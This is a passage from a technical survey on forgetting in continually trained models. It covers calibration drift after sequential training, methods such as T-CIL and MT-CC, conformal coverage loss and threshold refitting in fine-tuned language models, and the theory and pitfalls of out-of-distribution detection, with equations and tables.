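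The data mix is another possible explanation. The controlled experiments usually taught one narrow task, and supervised training does the most damage in that setting. A broad set of example answers exercises many old skills, so it works partly like replay. Harmon's group also suggest that reinforcement learning and supervised training on the same subject cover similar ground, which would make the range of the data more important than the method.

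One pair of models with 7 billion weights reverses the controlled result. Qwen2.5 Math Instruct, which used reinforcement learning, lost 21.4%, while a supervised model with the same starting point lost 8.7%. But the first model's losses came mainly from not following the prompt, and it sometimes produced random text in several languages. Finished models differ in too many ways for this comparison to overturn the controlled experiments. Still, the survey suggests that the choice of data can matter more in practice than the choice of method.

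### Why academic tests show heavier losses

Forgetting is far greater in standard tests of continual learning. In *The Gentle Collapse*, Anwar, Wagner and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on 100 classes in five stages while replaying stored images. Accuracy on earlier classes still fell by an average of 53 points. With 200 classes in ten stages, it fell by 55. In these class-incremental tests, new classes compete with the old ones for every answer. Developers of language models, by contrast, usually start from a model with broad knowledge and often train it on a mixture of subjects.

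Accuracy can also make these losses look more complete than they are. When accuracy on a class had dropped to zero, the right label still ranked around 36th of 100 in a typical case, while a random ordering would put it at about 50th. Part of that advantage may come from classes the network hadn't yet learned and therefore ranked last.

Accuracy can drop just as sharply in language models when researchers train them on one narrow task after another. Zheng and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on eight tasks in sequence, including mathematics and code completion. Accuracy on a task sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded while the model trained on later ones, so anyone testing it at the low point would have concluded that the skill was lost.

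## Does confidence fall when knowledge is lost?

Forgetting would be less dangerous if a model became less confident as it lost knowledge, because users could see which answers to doubt. In image classifiers that learn new classes in stages, confidence falls much less than accuracy. Yun and colleagues followed the first group of classes each network learned, from the end of the first stage to the end of the last. The networks replayed a small store of old images throughout.

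| Image collection | Accuracy at first | Confidence at first | Accuracy at the end | Confidence at the end | Final gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes, 5 stages) | 98.8% | 96.1% | 20.4% | 91.4% | 71.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes, 10 stages) | 85.6% | 92.6% | 30.8% | 75.1% | 44.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes, 10 stages) | 70.6% | 88.5% | 4.7% | 69.8% | 65.1 |

The CIFAR-10 network was slightly underconfident at first. By the end, it misclassified about four fifths of these images, with an average confidence above 90%. On Tiny-ImageNet, confidence rose by about one percentage point in the second half of the sequence, while accuracy fell from 9.1% to 4.7%.

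### Why old classes get confident new labels

The cross-entropy loss pushes on every class's logit at each training step. For one example, its slope with respect to the logit of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training moves each logit against this slope. A picture of a new class therefore raises that class's logit and lowers all the others, including those of every old class.

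Only images of old classes push those classes' logits back up, and training includes few of them. In the last stage on CIFAR-100, each new class had about 450 training images, while the 90 old classes shared 2,000 stored images, or about 22 each.

The network uses the same features for many classes, so training on new classes also changes its response to old pictures. Suppose that, for a photograph of a cat, it produces logits of 6 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for lorry, a class it will learn later. Its confidence in "cat" is 98%. If later training lowers the two old logits by 4 and raises the one for lorry by 7, the network answers "lorry" with 99% confidence. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the output probabilities don't show that the logit for cat has fallen from 6 to 2.

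The mix of training images fits this explanation. In the last stage, new classes made up about 98% of the training images on CIFAR-10, 83% on Tiny-ImageNet and 69% on CIFAR-100, and the final gaps in the table follow the same order. The data sets also differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

Replay can also add to the overconfidence. *T-CIL* (Hwang, Kim and Whang, 2025) found that a network trained on CIFAR-100 in stages classified almost all its stored images correctly but did much worse on unseen images of the same classes. The network had in effect memorised the stored images, so it could keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident on the few old images it still saw.

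### When confidence might fall first

In *Calibration of Continual Learning Models* (Li, Piccoli and colleagues, 2024), the measurements of plain sequential training show overconfidence, although the paper's opening diagram shows a model whose confidence about cats drops much faster than its accuracy. After ten stages on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 7.9% and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.724. Underconfidence could explain at most 0.079 of that error, because accuracy can't exceed confidence by more than the accuracy itself, so the rest must be overconfidence. The ECE was also larger than the accuracy in the other three tests, which used digits, satellite images and Atari games, so there must have been some overconfidence in those too.

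Both patterns are possible in principle, depending on how far the logits have moved. In a two-class network, a logit lead of 4 for the correct class gives 98% confidence. If new training shrinks that lead to 1, the answer is still right, but confidence falls to 73%. If the wrong class then leads by 1, confidence is again 73%, and if its lead grows to 4, the network is wrong with 98% confidence. Confidence should therefore dip while answers are changing and recover once the new classes have taken over. Mild interference could match the diagram, but the severe forgetting in these experiments doesn't match it.

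### Why one temperature is not enough

Temperature scaling works well only if all groups of images need roughly the same correction. Suppose a network's top logit leads by 4 on every image, but the network gets 90% of new-class images right and 60% of old-class ones. The new classes need a temperature of 1.8 and the old ones 9.9. With equal numbers of old-class and new-class images, the best single temperature is 3.6, which lowers confidence to 75% on every image. That is 15 points too low for the new classes and 15 too high for the old ones. The overall ECE would still be zero, since 75% of all answers are right.

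Real errors cancel out less completely. With a single temperature, Yun's group measured an ECE of 0.009 for a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 at once. Networks that learned the classes in stages averaged 0.060, even with the best available method for choosing the temperature.

They also sorted predictions by the gap between the two highest logits, split them into ten equal groups, and fitted a separate temperature to each group. In the jointly trained network, the best temperature stayed close to 2 throughout. In the sequentially trained network, it rose from 1.6 for the smallest gaps to 3.8 for the largest, so the predictions that most clearly favored one answer needed the strongest correction.

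Fitting even one good temperature is difficult without held-out examples of the old classes. Li and colleagues kept some and replayed them whenever they fitted the correction. For a network that used ordinary replay on CIFAR-100, this reduced the ECE from 0.384 to 0.146, while using held-out examples of only the newest classes reduced it to 0.237.

But accuracy also fell, from 40.4% without correction to 23.2% with temperature scaling and 15.3% with the added replay. Temperature scaling can't change a finished network's answers, so the drop probably happened because the group left each fitted temperature in place while training on the next classes.

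Holding out examples can also lower accuracy, because the network can't train on them. When Hwang and colleagues reserved a quarter of the stored images for calibration, average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 53.6%, compared with 56.3% when the network trained on all of them.

### T-CIL

T-CIL, a method from Hwang's group, needs held-out images only of the newest classes. For the old classes, it reuses the stored training images. The network gets nearly all of these right, which makes its confidence seem to need no reduction. T-CIL therefore alters the images until the network makes mistakes.

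1. Fit an ordinary temperature on the held-out images of the new classes.
2. Use the stored images to find the average internal features of every class.
3. Choose a wrong class for each stored image. For an old-class image, this is the class with the most similar features. For a new-class image, it is the class with the least similar features.
4. Change each image's pixels slightly, so that the network leans towards the chosen wrong class.
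5. Adjust the size of the change until the altered new-class images give the same temperature as in step 1.
6. Apply a change of that size to all the stored images, old and new, and fit the final temperature on the results.

The change in step 4 is

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\bigl(\nabla_x L(x, y')\bigr)$$

where $x$ is the image, $y'$ the chosen wrong class and $\epsilon$ the size of the change to each pixel. The same $\epsilon$ causes more errors on old-class images because they have a shorter way to go. This imitates the real difference in accuracy between old and new classes, which the developer can't measure directly.

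On CIFAR-100, the average ECE was 0.277 without correction, 0.163 with ordinary temperature scaling on the new classes and 0.057 with T-CIL. T-CIL's low ECE depended on how it chose the wrong class. The ECE was 0.164 when it always used the nearest class, 0.145 when it always used the farthest and 0.151 when it chose at random.

T-CIL was less successful elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, it only reduced the ECE from 0.282 to 0.177. On Tiny-ImageNet, it made calibration slightly worse for a network whose training method already rescaled the logits of the new classes. T-CIL also assumes that the network does worse on old classes than on new ones, which would hold less well if another method prevented forgetting.

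### MT-CC

MT-CC, the method from Yun's group, adds a second temperature. It starts with the altered images that T-CIL produces and splits them in half. A very small single-layer network then learns to sort the first half into two groups, using the gap between the two highest logits, the total probability on old classes, the total on new classes, and the probability of each class.

Each group has its own temperature, and training adjusts the sorting and the temperatures together. It rewards a high probability for the right answer and penalises any gap between a group's average confidence and its accuracy. The system then refits the two temperatures on the second half of the images, keeping the sorting fixed. When a user submits an image, the small network assigns it to a group, and the system divides the logits by that group's temperature. The next stage starts from these settings.

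MT-CC lowered the average ECE on CIFAR-100 to 0.045, from 0.060 with T-CIL. But most of its improvement over ordinary temperature scaling came from T-CIL's altered images. Without them, MT-CC's ECE was 0.160, compared with 0.161 for ordinary scaling.

MT-CC's two groups only partly match the old and new classes. The group with the higher temperature contained most of the new-class images but also many old ones. An old-class image that the network misclassifies as new with high confidence needs strong correction, while one it still classifies correctly may not. When Yun and colleagues used the true class of each image to split old from new perfectly, the ECE was 0.060, no better than with one temperature.

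Neither method restores lost knowledge, since both leave the network's answers unchanged. At best, they make the network less confident in its wrong answers. On Tiny-ImageNet, MT-CC still left an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.158.

The problem is much smaller in networks that forget less. Yun's group also tested a vision transformer, which kept an average accuracy of 91% on CIFAR-100. Its ECE was only 0.062 before any correction, and ordinary temperature scaling raised it slightly, to 0.064. MT-CC lowered it to 0.046.

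### Sets of answers with a promised success rate

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a confidence. The method is designed to guarantee that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The share of sets that actually contain it is called the conformal coverage.

To build the sets, a developer gives the model labelled examples that it hasn't trained on. Each gets a score

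$$s(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer $y$. A low score means that the model found the right answer likely. For $n$ examples and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

when the scores run from smallest to largest. With 200 examples and 90% coverage, this is 201 × 0.9 = 180.9, rounded up to 181, so the threshold is the 181st smallest score. For a new question, the set includes every answer with a score no higher than the threshold.

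If the threshold is 2.3, the set includes all answers with a probability of at least about 10%. A model that gives four options 70%, 20%, 6% and 4% would return the first two.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new question comes from the same source as the 200 examples, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the combined ranking of 201 scores. It therefore has a 181/201 chance, just over 90%, of being among the lowest 181. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although the sets will have to be larger if the model is poor.

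But the argument holds only if all the scores come from the same model. Fine-tuning changes the scores, so a threshold from the old model no longer guarantees anything.

Coverage can fall without any change in accuracy. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 55% and the right answer 30%. A prediction set containing every answer above a 10% cut-off includes the right one. After fine-tuning, the model gives them 95% and 4%. Its top answer is wrong both times, so accuracy hasn't changed, but the set no longer includes the right answer.

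### Coverage in language models

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, measured this loss in five language models with 410 million to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on several sequences of tasks, such as judging sentiment, classifying news and answering legal or medical questions, without changing the thresholds they had set at the start. Across seven sequences, coverage fell by an average of about 21 percentage points and accuracy by about 5. The most striking case was Llama 3 8B, whose coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 over a sequence of language tasks while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value.

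Methods that reduce forgetting helped much less with coverage. On the hardest sequence, which mixed several kinds of change, the same Llama model lost 8.3 points of accuracy and 33.1 points of coverage under plain fine-tuning. Elastic weight consolidation reduced the losses to 4.1 and 28.5 points. Replaying 5% of the old data reduced the accuracy loss to 1.7 points, but coverage still fell by 22.8. Replay keeps the right answers ranked first, but their probabilities still change, and coverage at a fixed threshold depends on those probabilities.

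In one experiment, changes in accuracy explained only 18% of the variation in coverage loss across tasks and training steps, while the largest shift in the distribution of scores explained 89%. The second result partly follows from the definition of coverage. Coverage is the share of right answers whose scores fall below the threshold, so a change in coverage is a shift in the score distribution at that point.

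### Refitting the thresholds

Shihab's group proposes calibration replay, in which the developer keeps 200 labelled examples of each task and never trains on them. After each update, the developer rescores these examples with the new model and refits each task's threshold. This requires no extra training, and eight tasks need only 1,600 stored examples. The table compares calibration replay with other corrections for the Llama model on the hardest sequence.

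| Correction | Coverage loss, in points |
|---|---|
| None, original thresholds | 33.1 |
| One threshold, refitted on the newest task | 12.8 |
| A separate temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold, refitted on all tasks together | 5.6 |
| A separate threshold for each task, 200 examples | 1.8 |
| A separate threshold for each task, 1,000 fresh examples | 1.1 |

A loss of 1.8 points is about as good as one can expect from 200 examples, since the random choice of examples typically changes coverage by about two points. A single threshold for all tasks does worse because it guarantees 90% coverage only on average, so it could cover 98% of the questions in one task and 82% in another.

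Refitting shows that much of the loss came from outdated thresholds. It doesn't show that the models' answers remained useful, because Shihab and colleagues don't report the size of the refitted sets. A model that had completely forgotten a four-option task could still reach 90% coverage by listing nearly all the options every time. Sets that large would at least show the user that the model was uncertain, unlike a confident wrong answer.

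The method also requires correctly labelled examples of every task, and the system must be able to identify which task a question belongs to so that it can use the right threshold. A hospital may be able to meet both requirements, but a general chatbot usually receives questions without a task label.

The study's largest single drop in coverage was on a task the model hadn't yet trained on. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights was to learn six language tasks in turn. Training on the first, judging sentiment, cut its coverage on the fourth from 0.87 to 0.34. The fourth task was deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the model had scored 30% on it, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. It had no skill there to lose, so the drop wasn't forgetting and shows only that training on one task can make a threshold for another useless.

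Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. In the run the study details, the Pythia model finished the sequence with average coverage of 93%, above the 90% target, but the summary reports a 15-point loss for the same model and sequence, averaged over three runs. The finding that old thresholds fail after fine-tuning is sound, since theory predicts it, but the size of the typical loss needs confirmation.

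### Learning confidence from a teacher that sees the answer

Post-training can make a model's confidence stop matching its skill even without forgetting. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and training moves the probabilities it gives each token closer to those a teacher model would have given. The teacher is often the same model with extra help in its prompt, such as a correct solution. Because the student trains on its own answers, this method has some of the advantages of on-policy data for avoiding forgetting.

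In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to end each answer with a stated confidence. A confidence near 1.0 is reasonable for a teacher model that can see the solution. The student model learns to state the same confidence, even though it won't have the solution when people use it.

Let $\mu(x)$ be the student's chance of answering question $x$ correctly, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the teacher's chance with the helpful material $z$. If the help raises the teacher's chance on average, then

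$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_T(x,z) - \mu(x)\bigr] > 0$$

and confidence that is right for the teacher is too high for the student. A student that solves a problem 40% of the time might learn to state 98%.

To correct this, the student answers each training question several times without help, and training counts how often it is right. If it is right on 6 of 8 attempts, training replaces the confidence in both its answer and the teacher's prompt with 0.75. The rest of the training stays the same, so the student still learns from the teacher how to solve the problem.

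The table gives results for Qwen3 8B on chemistry questions and on choosing software tools. "Ranking" is the chance that a right answer gets strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. Unlike AUROC, it gives no credit for ties.

| Task | Training | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | None | 31.0% | 89.7% | 0.587 | 0.307 |
| Chemistry | Ordinary distillation | 49.1% | 97.2% | 0.486 | 0.387 |
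| Chemistry | Corrected confidence | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.266 | 0.599 |
| Tools | None | 64.7% | 97.1% | 0.324 | 0.396 |
| Tools | Ordinary distillation | 67.6% | 99.6% | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| Tools | Corrected confidence | 70.6% | 69.9% | 0.228 | 0.555 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary distillation makes overconfidence worse, but these figures only partly support this. Stated confidence rose on both tasks. On chemistry, accuracy rose more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 58.7 to 48.1 points. Distillation more clearly damaged the ranking of answers by confidence on tool use, where the model stated almost total certainty about nearly everything.

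The corrected model wasn't perfectly calibrated either. It was underconfident by almost 12 points on chemistry. On tool use, its average confidence nearly matched its accuracy, but an ECE of 0.228 means its confidence was often too high or too low on particular groups of answers.

The researchers also trained the model on tool use first and chemistry second. Ordinary distillation then gave an ECE of 0.513 on chemistry, while corrected confidence gave 0.126 at similar accuracy. They call this "calibration forgetting", but the model had just learned chemistry, and the ECE after training on chemistry alone was already 0.486. Learning the tasks in sequence therefore added little to the error.

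Their results on tool use show more clearly how skill and confidence separate. A sequentially trained model had an accuracy of 64.7% but a ranking score of zero, meaning it never gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one.

Other methods change the reward in reinforcement learning to penalise misplaced confidence. One, RLCR, achieved an ECE of 0.143 on chemistry but an accuracy of only 65.8%. A stronger version of distillation combined with corrected confidence had a similar ECE, 0.141, and an accuracy of 80.3%. The correction needs several answers per training question and some way to check them. Without an answer key, comparing the student's answers with one from the teacher worked almost as well.

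### Confidence scores after ordinary fine-tuning

Developers often compute a confidence score from a model's token probabilities, or from how much its answers vary when they sample several. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested whether such scores remain useful after supervised fine-tuning, using 216 combinations of 12 scores, six models and three tasks (translation, answering questions about a text, and mathematics). It doesn't cover confidence that a model states in words.

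The study calls its measure calibration, but it tests ranking, by rejecting the least confident outputs first and tracking the quality of those that remain:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $A$ is the area under the resulting quality curve, so a perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one scores 0. Fine-tuning worsened the measure in 112 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and improved it in 104 (47 of them statistically significant).

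Scores based on token probabilities tended to become overconfident after fine-tuning. One model was asked whether lightning ever strikes twice in the same place. It correctly answered yes with a score of 0.39 before fine-tuning, but answered no with a score of 0.70 afterwards. Scores that compare several answers tended to become underconfident. The scores also depended on how closely an output resembled the fine-tuning data, regardless of the output's quality.

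The nearly even split between better and worse may partly reflect how the researchers counted. For a small model called BART on translation, they report 0.209 for average token probability and −0.208 for average token entropy. The two quantities carry much the same information, but entropy is high when a model is unsure. If the researchers did not reverse the sign for entropy, some of the combinations they counted as worse were really better. Either way, the measure was unstable, changing by as much as 0.29 between consecutive passes through the training data.

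## Can a system tell that an input is new?

A network that has learned only cats and dogs will label a photograph of a lorry as one or the other. Lowering its confidence helps a little, but the best response is to give no label. In a separate step, the system computes a score $S(x)$ that should be high for familiar inputs, and rejects the input if the score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. A rejected input can go to a person or to a cautious fallback.

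A detector can reject a familiar input, called a false alarm, or accept a new one, called a miss. Developers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, which fixes the false alarm rate at 5%, and then compare detectors by how many new inputs they miss. Setting the threshold this way requires no examples of new inputs.

### Scores, and training on outliers

The simplest score is the network's own confidence, its highest softmax probability:

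$$S(x) = \max_k p_k$$

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) warns that the probability a network assigns to its predicted class is misleading on its own. It can still be used to detect new inputs if they get lower values than familiar ones, even when all the values are too high.

Softmax discards some useful information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12, 4 and 2 give a confidence of 99.96%, and so do logits of 8, 0 and −2. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level:

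$$S(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The negative of this quantity is called the energy. In the example, the scores are about 12 and 8. In a test on real images, confidence was 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but their scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six sets of new images, the energy score reduced a CIFAR-10 network's average miss rate from 51.0% to 33.0%. The score can still have the problem in Hein's theorem, because logits can grow without limit far from the training data.

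Another approach looks at the features that the network computes just before its logits. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of an input, $\mu_c$ their average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the table of their variances and covariances. The Mahalanobis score is

$$S(x) = -\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the nearest class, relative to how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A difference of 2 in the first feature adds 1 to the squared distance, while the same difference in the second adds 16. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), this score distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from unfamiliar images better than Euclidean distance or softmax confidence did.

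Developers can also train the network on sample outliers, images that belong to none of its classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a term to the usual loss:

$$L = -\log p_y(x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')$$

Here $x$ is a familiar image of class $y$, and $x'$ is an outlier. The second term is lowest when the network gives each of its $K$ classes the same probability. The researchers set the threshold to catch 95% of new images, then counted false alarms, or familiar images flagged as new. This reverses the usual practice. For a CIFAR-10 network, the false alarm rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5%.

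The outliers in training came from different collections than those in the test, so what the network learned generalised beyond the outliers it had seen. A network for house numbers, trained with natural photographs as outliers, even became better at detecting emojis. But the choice of outliers matters. When the outliers were images distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds of outliers.

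### Why most alarms can be false

Benchmarks usually contain many new inputs. In Hendrycks's tests there was one for every five familiar ones. In use, they may be far rarer, and then even a good detector mostly rejects familiar inputs. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is new, and the detector catches a share $d$ of them with a false alarm rate of $f$, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

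The table applies this to 100,000 inputs, with a detector that catches 85% of new inputs and has a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Share of inputs that are new | New inputs caught | False alarms | Correct share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 42,500 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 1 in 6 | 14,167 | 4,167 | 77% |
| 1 in 100 | 850 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85 | 4,995 | 1.7% |

In the last row, a person would have to check about 5,000 alarms to find 85 new inputs. Catching all 100 would only raise the share of correct alarms to 2%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% while the system still caught 85 new inputs, but with a stricter threshold it would normally miss more of them. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common new inputs are.

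### Foreign inputs and near ones

Detectors do much better on new inputs that look nothing like the training data than on ones that resemble it. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 scores for detecting new inputs on an image classifier called EVA02-L. The best score for each set of images failed to flag 1.2% of photographs of unfamiliar plants, 16.9% of NINCO (a carefully checked set of images from other classes) and 65.0% of the paper's new benchmark.

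The new benchmark came from mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project had rechecked 50,000 of its labelled images and left 2,597 without a class. Annotators examined these again and kept 655 that showed nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and whose subject they could name. One was a Denison barb, a small striped fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. People had already mislabelled these images once, so they are harder than the new inputs a system would typically meet. The result is still poor for a classifier that gets 91.5% of familiar images right. The small size of the set can't explain it, since chance would move the figure by less than four points.

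*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a similarly wide gap. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its detector missed 60.1% of CIFAR-10 photographs but only 0.01% of handwritten digits. Near inputs aren't always harder to detect, though. In *AOE* (2026), the softmax score of a CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 88.0% on near inputs and 90.7% on foreign ones, but for a CIFAR-100 network it had 80.3% on near inputs and 77.8% on foreign ones. Which score works best can also depend on the kind of input. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025) found that energy did better on near inputs, while a feature-based score called Residual did better on foreign ones.

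### Generative models and likelihood

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a generative model can be much worse than a classifier at judging whether an image is unusual. This may be surprising, because a generative model learns the distribution of the images themselves, $p(x)$, while a classifier learns only what separates its classes.

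"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" reports tests of a model called Glow, trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. The paper measures how likely an image is under the model in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value, so a lower figure means a more likely image. Glow averaged 3.386 on its training photographs and 2.389 on images of house numbers, which it had never seen. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so a difference of about one bit per value makes the house numbers about $2^{3000}$ times as likely. Two other types of generative model also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs.

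Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that the most likely inputs need not be typical ones. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, yet almost every real sequence has about 70 heads. Likewise, a model can give an image a likelihood too high to be typical of its training data. The researchers' test for typical rather than high likelihood detected new images in several difficult cases. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that new data receive overly high likelihoods particularly when they are simpler than the training data.

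### Can detection be learned at all?

An algorithm that trains only on familiar data has to guess what new inputs will look like. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 paper, asked when such a guess can succeed. They call detection learnable if some algorithm $A$ approaches the best possible error as its training set $S$ grows:

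$$\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_h R_D(h)\bigr] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

$R_D(h)$ is the average error of a decision rule $h$ on a mixture $D$ of familiar and new inputs, and $n$ is the number of training examples. The same algorithm must succeed on every mixture under consideration.

They proved that this is impossible if the mixtures are unrestricted, because familiar and new inputs can then overlap. For example, suppose a fifth of familiar images are blurry, and half of the images a system meets are new. If no new image is blurry, the system should accept blurry images. If every new image is blurry, it should reject blurry images, because five out of six of them are new. The training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm can't learn which rule to use, however much data it has.

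"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" (Fang et al., 2022) proves that a system sometimes can't learn to detect new inputs even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. Detection does become learnable under some realistic conditions, for example when new images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. The paper concludes that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

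In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider these results too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They turned several of the negative results into positive ones by adopting a looser standard, non-uniform learnability, which lets the bound on the amount of data vary from case to case.

### Do the scores answer the wrong question?

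*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a more practical objection. Softmax and energy scores measure whether the network is unsure which label to choose, and distance scores measure whether the network's features for an input are unusual. Neither property is the same as being new. A network may be unsure how to label a photograph showing both a cup and a spoon, even though the image is familiar. A network that never had to tell dogs from cats may also confidently label a dog as a cat.

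The group trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped so much that the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. On ImageNet, scores based on label uncertainty had an AUROC of only about 0.6 when the familiar images contained several objects.

The researchers tested how much of the error better scores could remove by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and new images. A real detector wouldn't have the new images to train on. Even with the largest model, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set stayed below 95%. They call the remaining error irreducible, although a non-linear classifier might have reduced it. Ordinary scores did worse because they gave weight to irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points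 on average, but features chosen for one set of new images could make detection worse on another.

They found problems with the usual remedies too:

- With more familiar data, the probable settings of the weights agree more, so averaging over them lowers confidence less, but new inputs don't become any rarer. In a test of the last-layer Laplace method, detection got worse as the training set grew.
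- Training on outliers made a CIFAR-10 network more than 10% less accurate on familiar classes under changed conditions, because it had learned to be uncertain about unusual images in general.
- Better generative models aren't necessarily better detectors. Bayes' rule makes the odds that an input is new proportional to $p(x \mid \text{new})/p(x)$, and knowing $p(x)$ alone doesn't determine this ratio.

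A generative model that fits the familiar data perfectly can be worse at detecting new inputs than a badly wrong one. For example, suppose each input is a single number, and familiar and new inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data has an AUROC of 0.855, because it also gives low likelihood to familiar inputs far below 0. A model wrongly centred far to the left reaches 0.921, because it ranks smaller numbers as more familiar.

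### Detection for a stated purpose

Defenders of detection can reply that few applications need to recognise every kind of new input. A developer who can specify which changes matter can choose a detection score, or collect outliers, for those changes. Fang's group similarly proved that detection is learnable under specific conditions.

The experiments in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* give this reply some support. The researchers also tested models that match images to text, which can compare a photograph with the names of things outside ImageNet as well as its own classes:

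$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{known}} a(x,t)}{\sum_{\text{known}} a(x,t) + \sum_{\text{other}} a(x,t)}$$

where $a(x,t)$ measures how well image $x$ matches name $t$. Without any outside names, eight models missed an average of 77.8% of the new images. When a language model supplied 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, they missed 58.6%. Given the correct names, they missed only 13.8%. A developer wouldn't normally have those names, but the result means that the models' features could distinguish most of these images once the system knew what to look for.

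A network can be trained with an extra class for "anything else", but how well this works depends on the examples the developer chooses for that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like the familiar classes. No list of examples will be complete where every new input is new in a different way.

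### Finding the task is a form of detection

In class-incremental learning, detection isn't just an optional safeguard. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, proved that a model needs it to choose the right class. If no two tasks share a class, the probability of class $j$ from task $k$ is

$$P(j,k \mid x) = P(j \mid x, k)\;P(k \mid x)$$

The first factor is the choice within a task, and the second is finding the task. If a model gives the right task a probability of 50%, and the right class within it 90%, it gives the right answer only 45%. Because the probabilities multiply, the cross-entropy losses add:

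$$-\log P(j,k \mid x) = -\log P(j \mid x,k) - \log P(k \mid x)$$

Task-incremental learning removes the second loss by giving the network the task's identity. That is why the digit network described earlier did much better when it was given the pair of digits to choose between.

Finding the task is closely related to detecting new inputs. Give each task a detector whose output $d_k(x)$ is the probability that $x$ belongs to that task. To each detector, inputs from all the other tasks are new. Dividing by the total gives a probability for each task:

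$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{d_k(x)}{\sum_j d_j(x)}$$

Suppose that every detector gives the correct verdict a probability of at least $a$. The right task then gets at least $a$, and each of the other $T-1$ tasks gets at most $1-a$ before the division, so

$$P(\text{right task} \mid x) \ge \frac{a}{a + (T-1)(1-a)}$$

With $a = 0.99$, this is 92% for ten tasks but 50% for 100. Good detectors therefore guarantee good task-finding, but they must improve as the number of tasks grows.

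The converse also holds. A model that gives the right class a high probability must give that class's task at least as high a probability, because a task's probability is the sum of its classes' probabilities. It must also give every other task a low probability, so its task probabilities can serve as good detectors. Kim and colleagues conclude that good detection and choosing well among the classes within each task are necessary and sufficient for good class-incremental learning.

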